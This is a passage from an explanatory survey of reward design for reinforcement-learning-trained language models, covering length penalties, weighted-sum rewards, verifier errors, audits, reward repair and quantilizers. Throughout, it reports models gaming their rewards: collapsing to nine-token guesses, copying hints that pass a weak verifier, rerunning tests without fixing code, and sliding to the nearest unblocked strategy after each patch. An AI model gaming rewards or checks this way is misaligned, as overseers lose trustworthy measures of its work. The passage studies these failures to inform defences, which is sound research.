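Peng and colleagues change the penalty to compare the length of each correct answer only with the other correct answers. They also multiply the penalty by the share of attempts that succeeded, so it has a quarter of its full strength when a quarter of the attempts are right. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics (GSM8K) and a 2025 mathematics competition (AIME).

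| Training | GSM8K correct | GSM8K tokens | AIME correct | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| Plain penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| Adjusted penalty | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

The plain penalty cut accuracy most on the easy problems, where it also removed nearly four fifths of the tokens. The run with this penalty used a different training algorithm from the run without a penalty, so the penalty may not have caused all of the loss. The run with the adjusted penalty used the same algorithm as the run without one, and across four benchmarks it used 19 percent fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. With a second model, the adjusted penalty cut tokens by 26 percent and accuracy by 0.3 points.

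A plain length penalty also makes accuracy collapse once it pushes answers below the length the model needs to solve the problem. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a very high penalty can push the reward for a long correct answer towards zero, so training does little to favour that answer over a wrong one.

Designers also can't rely on an added term's weight to have a simple effect. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), answers became far too long when the length reward had a lower weight than the accuracy reward, and they were still too long when it had a higher weight. The paper attributes this to a mismatch in scale between the two rewards, which let the accuracy reward dominate the updates whatever its nominal weight.

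### When the easy term wins

Verma's search agent shows how a weighted sum can go wrong in an ordinary project. Its reward was the sum of five terms, one for correctness and four for how it searched and used the results. It could therefore get the full score on those four even when its answer was wrong.

The reward worked early in training, and at step 500 the agent gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8 percent of test questions. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9 percent. It was making only about one search per question, and 88 percent of its answers looked well supported by the retrieved text. Around step 1,302, its responses reached the length limit and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, so he blamed the reward.

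He then found that removing the behavioural terms could also cause failure. An agent trained only for correct answers collapsed by about step 600, sending many redundant queries that didn't improve its answers. Verma argues for keeping the extra terms because a penalty for searching discourages pointless searches, and because several different rewards are less likely to all stop providing a useful signal at once.

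Verma's evidence for these explanations is thin. He trained only a small set of added parameters on one small model, and most of his tests of individual terms are unfinished. The run without the reward for supported answers ran out of memory, he paused the run without the penalty for searching at about step 250, and he had no results for the run without the penalty for repeated queries. In a later comparison, an agent trained on the plain sum of the rewards did not collapse, but it did worse than one whose behavioural points depended on correctness. The measurements are also noisy. Two evaluations of another version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8 and 23.1 percent. That gap is larger than the drop he attributes to reward hacking, and the set-ups of the two evaluations differed in some way he had not identified.

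Other work supports the point that rewarding correctness alone may not be enough. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) trained a search agent by rewarding only exactly correct answers. At the end of training, none of its 3,531 outputs had the required format, so it got nothing right. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a review of research on teams of agents, nobody has found a general principle for how large the penalty for a tool call should be.

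*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested weighted sums under controlled conditions. The models trained on the same problems with the same budget, and only the method of combining two rewards changed. One reward was always for correctness, and the other was for something easy, such as an answer under 200 tokens, a negative number as the final answer, or a program that finished within 3 milliseconds, which was too fast for any correct program. The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter model solved a problem in at least one of four attempts.

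| Reward | With short answers | With negative answers | With instant programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 63.4% | 59.3% |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 4.1% | 10.8% |
| Sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 21.3% | 61.6% | not tested |
| Easy reward only if correct | 58.1% | 63.2% | 58.5% |

When the rewards for correct and short answers were added with equal weight, the model's responses shrank to an average of nine tokens, just enough for a guess. Guessing can earn the highest total reward. Suppose a careful solution is right 60 percent of the time but always too long, while a guess is always short and almost never right. The careful solution earns 0.6 points on average and the guess earns about 1. Short correct solutions existed for some problems, but guessing was a more reliable way to earn a point.

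With negative answers, a lower weight on the easy reward prevented this for the larger model, but the smaller one, with 1.7 billion parameters, still gave negative answers 99.9 percent of the time. This happened because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. If none of the attempts at a hard problem is correct, the only rewards in the group are 0 and 0.1, which have the same effect as 0 and 1. Every problem that the model can't yet solve therefore pushes it towards the easy reward at full strength. In tests with weights from 0.1 to 0.5, a lower weight only delayed the smaller model's collapse.

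Giving the easy reward only to correct answers prevented the collapse. It lowered accuracy by about 5 points in the test with short answers, and responses were 44 percent shorter than with correctness alone. To decide which reward should depend on the other, Li and colleagues briefly trained the model on each one separately and measured its KL divergence per token from the original model. The easy rewards always moved it further, at least 2.8 times as far in the two main models, because the original model almost never uses shortcuts such as answering every question with the same guess. These results are strong evidence that adding rewards together can cause a failure. They don't show how often this happens in real projects, because the researchers invented the easy rewards and deliberately made the one for negative answers flawed.

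Adding a reliable reward to a faulty one does not always help either. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) combined an automatic check of the final answer with a score for each reasoning step, given by a scorer trained on labelled steps. Every model trained this way hacked the reward. The hacking was milder when the scorer was trained without labels, but a 7-billion-parameter model learned to write one correct step and stop.

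### Added terms that worked

Many of these studies were designed to find failures, so they are poor evidence of how often added terms fail. DeepSeek-AI's language-consistency score was an ordinary success, and others have followed, although their designers usually measured only a few kinds of behaviour.

Some repairs work on faults that designers can count. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models that had to list possible answers and sometimes listed more than 100, because the reward did not discourage extra guesses. The researchers multiplied the reward by 1 − λ(L − 1), where L is the number of items, with a minimum of zero. With λ = 0.1, a single answer keeps its full reward, a list of six keeps half, and a list of eleven or more gets none. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that described people's emotions and had learned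 to add extra emotion words, which raised the chance of a match. Because both penalties multiply the reward, a wrong answer gets no reward just for being short.

A small bonus can also help when it applies only to behaviour that is already partly right. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trained a model to complete tasks by calling software tools. One reward measured how many of the necessary calls the model made, which by itself encouraged extra calls. The researchers added a bonus for filling in the right values, but only on calls that matched a necessary one. With a weight of 0.1, the bonus improved results on three benchmarks. Much higher or lower weights did not produce similar gains.

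*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) added a penalty to stop the agent from exploiting another added term. That other term used a language-model judge to reward good working habits, such as repeatedly fixing and retesting a program. The agent could earn this reward by running the same test several times without fixing anything. The researchers wrote checks for such tricks, including repeated commands and commands that do nothing, and subtracted a point for each step that used one. The penalty never adds points, so the agent can't earn reward from it. The researchers report that it largely prevented the common tricks, but the checks cover only the patterns they listed.

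The best-measured success comes from work on confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained a model to state how likely each answer was to be right. The Brier score is the squared difference between this probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When a penalty on the Brier score is the whole objective, a model can easily exploit it by giving wrong answers with zero confidence. The model trained this way was right only 0.55 percent of the time.

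Subtracting the Brier score from a point for correctness closes that loophole. The model's average reward is highest when its stated confidence equals its probability p of being right. That reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², so it always rises as the model becomes more accurate. A model trained on this combination was right 66 percent of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average. A model trained with a reward for correctness alone was right 44 percent of the time, and the average difference was 46 points.

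## Does each patch lead the optimiser to the next loophole?

Most of the added terms that worked each dealt with a single fault that designers could see and count. AI safety researchers have long argued that such repairs will stop working as systems become more capable. When a patch removes an optimiser's highest-scoring strategy, the optimiser moves to a similar strategy that the patch does not cover. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem.

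The argument is that an optimiser chooses a bad strategy because it scores highest, and whatever raised that score usually raises the scores of similar strategies too. If designers penalise the strategy, the new best one is therefore likely to be a variant that falls just outside the penalty's definition. Suppose a system with the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin. If its designers exclude heroin, it may find another drug with much the same effect. The cleaning robot's rug route is also such a variant, because it breaks the same vase without the contact that the penalty measures.

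The argument also applies to patches that seem to work. After a patch, the best strategy available to the system may be a good one. But as the system becomes more capable, more strategies become available, and one of them may be a variant of X that nobody thought to exclude. Good test results today are therefore weak evidence about how a stronger version of the system will behave.

An early case is Eurisko, a program with which Douglas Lenat designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back from the fighting as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders so that they could swap places with damaged ships at the front. The tournament's directors changed the rules for 1982 to make swapping slower. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One let a damaged ship sink itself to avoid making the fleet less agile.

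### Do the preconditions hold for trained models?

The argument assumes three things:

- The system searches for whatever scores well, so the search continues after designers block one strategy.
- The domain is too rich for designers to list every relevant strategy.
- The designers have no complete definition of what they want.

Noughts and crosses is too simple for the problem to arise, because a designer who bans the centre square can check that none of the other eight squares gives the same advantage. Chess has far too many positions to list, but its rules define a win exactly, so a chess program doesn't need a series of patches to its goal.

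Language is rich enough, since Qwen2.5-7B has more than 10⁵¹ possible responses of just ten tokens. Whether designers can define what they want depends on the task. Checking a numerical answer comes close to a complete definition if only the answer matters. Unit tests leave out most possible inputs, and no checklist fully defines good medical advice.

The assumption that the optimiser compares every available strategy needs the most qualification. Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model and strengthens responses that the model happens to write, so it can't reward an exploit that never appears. If a model uses an exploit once in 10,000 responses, a run of 320 responses has about a 3 percent chance of including it, while a run of a million responses would include it about 100 times. So the next exploit is likely to be one that the model already tends to produce, even if it looks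 unlike the one that designers blocked. That may be why a length penalty led to overconfidence, which does not resemble padding.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin show that the effect of training can depend heavily on how common errors are at the start. They simulated small policies whose verifier, the automatic check that supplies the reward, accepted all the correct answers and some wrong ones. When errors made up 10 percent of accepted answers at the start, training raised true accuracy. At 30 percent, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout. In their simplest example, which has one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, the error gains on the correct answer only if the error is already more common. But the starting share was not the only factor, since in another simulation, changing only the features of the rejected answers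 changed whether accuracy eventually fell.

### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out?

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what a strong optimiser does to the things its objective omits. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and prefer more of each, but the system's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

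Their example is a system that recommends online content. People care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and limited attention caps the sum of their squares at 100. Suppose the designers reward only revenue and engagement, and the system starts from the invented values in the top row of the table.

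| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy score | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation helps at first because revenue and engagement are scarce. By the end, the system gives up 1.86 points of true value to gain 0.14 points on the proxy.

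Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. They also prove that the true value eventually falls below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and every extreme state is either impossible or undesirable. Changing the weights on the attributes in the objective does not change this result.

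Now suppose the designers notice the loss of diversity and add diversity to the objective. At the new optimum, revenue, engagement and diversity are each about 5.8 and well-being is zero, for a true value of 17.3. That is higher than at the start, so the patch was worth making, but well-being still falls as far as it can. If well-being could fall much further, and freed more resources as it fell, the patched objective could do as much harm as the original.

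These theorems assume that the system gets as close as possible to the highest proxy score. Real training often stops earlier, perhaps while the true value is still rising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One forbids the system from changing any attribute that its objective omits, as an ideal impact penalty would, so any gain on the proxy is a real gain. But in the example the system could gain nothing, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units of resources.

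The other remedy lets people replace the objective at regular intervals, each time rewarding the attributes for which extra resources would add the most value. In the example, they would reward revenue and engagement until all four attributes reached 5, then switch the system off at the highest true value possible. This works only if the system wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not stop them from changing its objective. People must also know which attributes matter most at each stage, so every replacement adds new information about what they want.

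### Why the training record is not enough

Checking answers by hand is expensive, so designers would like to find and remove exploits using only the data that training already produces. These data include the prompts, the model's answers, the verifier's verdicts and anything calculated from them, such as probabilities and gradients. Moya and colleagues prove that no such method is guaranteed to succeed, again assuming a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. To succeed, a method must make the accepted wrong answers rarer without making correct answers rarer.

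The proof swaps the labels on the accepted answers:

1. Divide the accepted answers into groups A and B. In one possible world, A is correct and B is wrong. In another, B is correct and A is wrong.
2. The verifier accepts both groups in both worlds. If training starts from the same model and makes the same random choices, it therefore produces the same record.
3. The correction uses only the record, so it changes the model in the same way in both worlds.
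4. Success in one world requires B to become rarer but not A. Success in the other requires A to become rarer but not B. No single change can do both.

Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts lists, and the tests contain only three lists. A program that sorts any list and one that returns memorised answers for those three will get the same test results. A person can tell which program is right by reading the code.

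The theorem shows that a penalty calculated only from the model's behaviour and the verifier's rewards cannot be guaranteed to work in general. A particular correction may still work, either because it happens to favour the correct group or because knowledge of the task rules out one of the two worlds.

A KL penalty limits the damage, because the probability of an accepted error can differ from the reference model's by at most √(KL/2). At a divergence of 0.02 nats, if the reference model makes such errors 1 percent of the time, the trained model can make them at most 11 percent of the time. But the theorem still applies to the KL penalty and to the gradient penalty that Ackermann and colleagues tested. If a verifier accepts everything, the reward is flat and the gradient penalty has no effect. The gradient penalty's good results in mathematics do not contradict the theorem, because they concern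 particular tasks.

An audit supplies the missing information because someone checks whether an accepted answer is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audited errors to estimate which changes to the model would make accepted errors more common, then push the model the other way. Correct answers and errors can depend on the same parameters, so this push could make both rarer. The method therefore removes the part of the push that would change how often the verifier accepts the model's answers. If the acceptance rate stays the same, accepted correct answers must become more common as accepted errors become rarer.

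They tested the method on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair of digits, so the correct answer had twelve digits. The verifier checked only the last two digits. The prompt also included a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning, so copying it passed the check. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mix of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. The table shows average results over five runs, on new combinations of rules and digits.

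| Training | Accepted | Correct | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | none |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | none |
| GRPO, auditing every accepted answer | 98.9% | 97.2% | 293 |
| GRPO, auditing a quarter of accepted answers | 99.5% | 95.2% | 72 |

An average of 72 audits was enough to reverse the result. Without the step that protects the acceptance rate, accuracy rose more slowly at first but ended about the same, at 98.4 percent with full auditing and 96.1 percent with a quarter as much. The labels therefore seem to have mattered more than the way the method used them.

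Auditing was easy in this test because the researchers had taught the model to copy the hint, which made the exploit common from the start, and because every audit gave the right label. In simulations where they fixed in advance which answers auditors could check, errors stayed common if the audits covered few answers. The language-model runs had no KL penalty, so they do not show how much a penalty alone would have helped.

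### Learning the rule behind a series of patches

One reply to the nearest unblocked strategy argument is that a system could treat patches as examples of a more general rule. If a robot breaks a white vase, then a blue one, then a red one, and designers ban each colour in turn, the robot could learn from those bans not to break vases of any colour. A more ambitious hope is that, given enough varied patches, a system could learn to obey restrictions nobody had written down, such as not imprisoning small children.

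This approach depends on which rule is easiest to learn. A rule against breaking vases is simpler than a list of forbidden colours, so a learner that favours simple rules will probably learn it. But sometimes the simplest rule is the wrong one. If a person gives rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" fits all the evidence and is simpler than any account of what the person wants. Lessons may also transfer only partly. Kovalenko and Redchych taught a small model to ask before irreversible steps, but it was less reliable with unfamiliar tools.

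The correction that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learn from a judge's comparisons with a reference policy is another way to generalise from examples. Their method, preference-based reward repair, updates the correction in rounds and trains a new policy after each update. Each update minimises the sum of three penalties:

- A penalty for disagreeing with the judge's choices.
- A penalty for changing the scores of behaviours in pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly.
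- A penalty for changing the score of the better behaviour in pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly.

The last penalty tends to make the software lower scores rather than raise them. This suits proxies that score certain behaviours too highly, which the researchers consider the usual cause of reward hacking. The weights on the last two penalties shrink over time, so the correction can still change other scores if the evidence warrants it.

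The cleaning robot's original scores were 8 for the direct route, 7 for the rug route and 5 for the careful route. If the reference policy takes the careful route, the judge prefers it to the direct route, and the software lowers the direct route's score below 5. The next policy takes the rug route, the judge again prefers the careful route, and the software lowers the rug route's score too. The optimiser has moved from one loophole to the next, as the argument predicts, but after two rounds the careful route scores highest. If the correction applies to the moment when the vase breaks, which the direct and rug routes share, one round may be enough.

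The researchers tested the method in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy, diabetes care and a robot watering tomatoes. After two updates, it matched the best alternative in traffic control and beat every alternative in the other three. By the end, it matched or beat the alternatives and outperformed the reference policy in all four. It also remained competitive when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network.

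Both the penalties and the comparisons mattered. Results were less stable with only the penalty for disagreeing with the judge, because the correction raised the scores of the reference policy's own mistakes. A rival method that learned a correction without comparing the policy with a reference often failed to repair the proxy, even when it had many preferences to learn from.

The researchers then trained policies on the repaired rewards for longer. Performance stayed the same or improved in traffic control and pandemic policy, but eventually deteriorated in diabetes care. The diabetes repair worked for the amount of optimisation used to develop it but failed with more, as expected from the nearest unblocked strategy argument. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the final policy is at least as good as the reference policy, but their proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a judge who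 makes no errors.

### Limiting how hard the system optimises

Another response is to stop the system from always taking the highest-scoring option. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several proposals for limiting optimisation in this way, including the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and chooses randomly among the remaining actions in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary optimiser restricted to actions that people might take.

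No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. The average harm that the proxy ignores therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/q, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives as 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01. Suppose that one human action in 1,000 causes $10,000 of damage, an average of $10 per action, and that the harmful action has the highest proxy score.

| System | How often it takes the harmful action | Average damage |
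|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 0.1% | $10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | $100 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | $1,000 |
| Ordinary optimiser | 100% | $10,000 |

This limit is stricter than a KL penalty. In the earlier example with honest, padded and exploiting answers, the reference policy gave the exploit 1 percent of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 gives the exploit 2 percent of the time and moves 0.69 nats from the reference. The best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1 moves about as far, 0.78 nats, but gives the exploit 29 percent of the time. KL divergence is an average, so a policy can put most of its permitted divergence into one high-reward response, whereas the quantilizer limits each response separately. However, the quantilizer gives the padded answer the other 98 percent of the time. It does not correct faults already common in the base distribution.

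Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when quantilizers have a useful guarantee, treating the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden part that the designers left out. If the hidden part is never positive and lowers people's reward by at most k on average, a quantilizer's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus k/q. But if hidden gains and losses can both be unlimited, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee, because large gains from some human actions could offset large losses from others, and a quantilizer might select mostly the actions with losses.

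Carey's analysis also shows that some weighted sums of proxy reward and imitation can lead to unlimited losses, whatever the weight, when actions vary continuously and the system always picks the single action with the best total. People almost never take exactly that action, so their demonstrations don't limit the harm it could do.

Carey trained quantilizers to imitate only the highest-scoring demonstrations in three games. In one game, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers achieved more true reward than the ordinary agents in all three games. In the hopping game, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than an agent that imitated all the demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than such an agent in a driving game and in pinball. The theoretical guarantee applied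 only in pinball.

A quantilizer might also get around its limit by building an ordinary optimiser, much as an agent with an impact penalty might build a helper. MIRI suggests that it would seldom do this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. Repeated decisions are harder to handle, because ten choices in a row with q = 0.1 could make a harmful sequence up to 10 billion times as likely as under the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm for the calculation, which is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

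Training a large model to behave like a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a researcher replying to comments on Forethought's newsletter. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests best-of-n sampling as a simpler substitute, which makes no action more than n times as likely as it was before.

Designers can go further and allow only strategies on a list that people have approved. The system then can't move to a neighbouring strategy that nobody thought to ban. A cleaning robot that may take only the careful route will keep the vase safe, but it will never discover a faster route that is just as safe. Designers can lengthen the list to recover some of this lost ability, but they have to check each addition, and approved actions may still do harm in combination.

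### Which patches carry new information?

The label-swapping proof suggests a simple test for any proposed patch, which is to ask whether the added term would change if the exploits and the correct answers were swapped. If it would not, the term does not distinguish them. An entropy bonus and a gradient penalty would stay the same, and so would a new weight on an existing term unless the designers chose it by checking the results. These changes can slow the optimiser down or spread its choices, but they protect against exploits only if the exploits are rare, form sharp peaks in the reward, or are otherwise easy to separate from good answers.

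A KL penalty contains only the information in its reference policy. If designers have good evidence that the reference rarely cheats, the penalty is a way to use that evidence, but it adds no information about behaviour that first appears during training, such as the silent conversations in Cohen and colleagues' experiment.

Audits and human comparisons pass the test, because their results depend on which behaviour people want. A penalty for breaking a vase also passes, but it covers only that object. A length penalty likewise reflects people's dislike of padding but carries no information about confidence, so a model's answers can become shorter and more overconfident without losing reward.

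Even useful information may not cover what the optimiser does next. A judge who has compared the direct route with the careful one, for example, has not yet seen the rug route. After each patch, designers therefore need people or tools that can recognise an exploit to label the new behaviour. If auditors cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing error, they will repeat the verifier's mistake however many audits they run.
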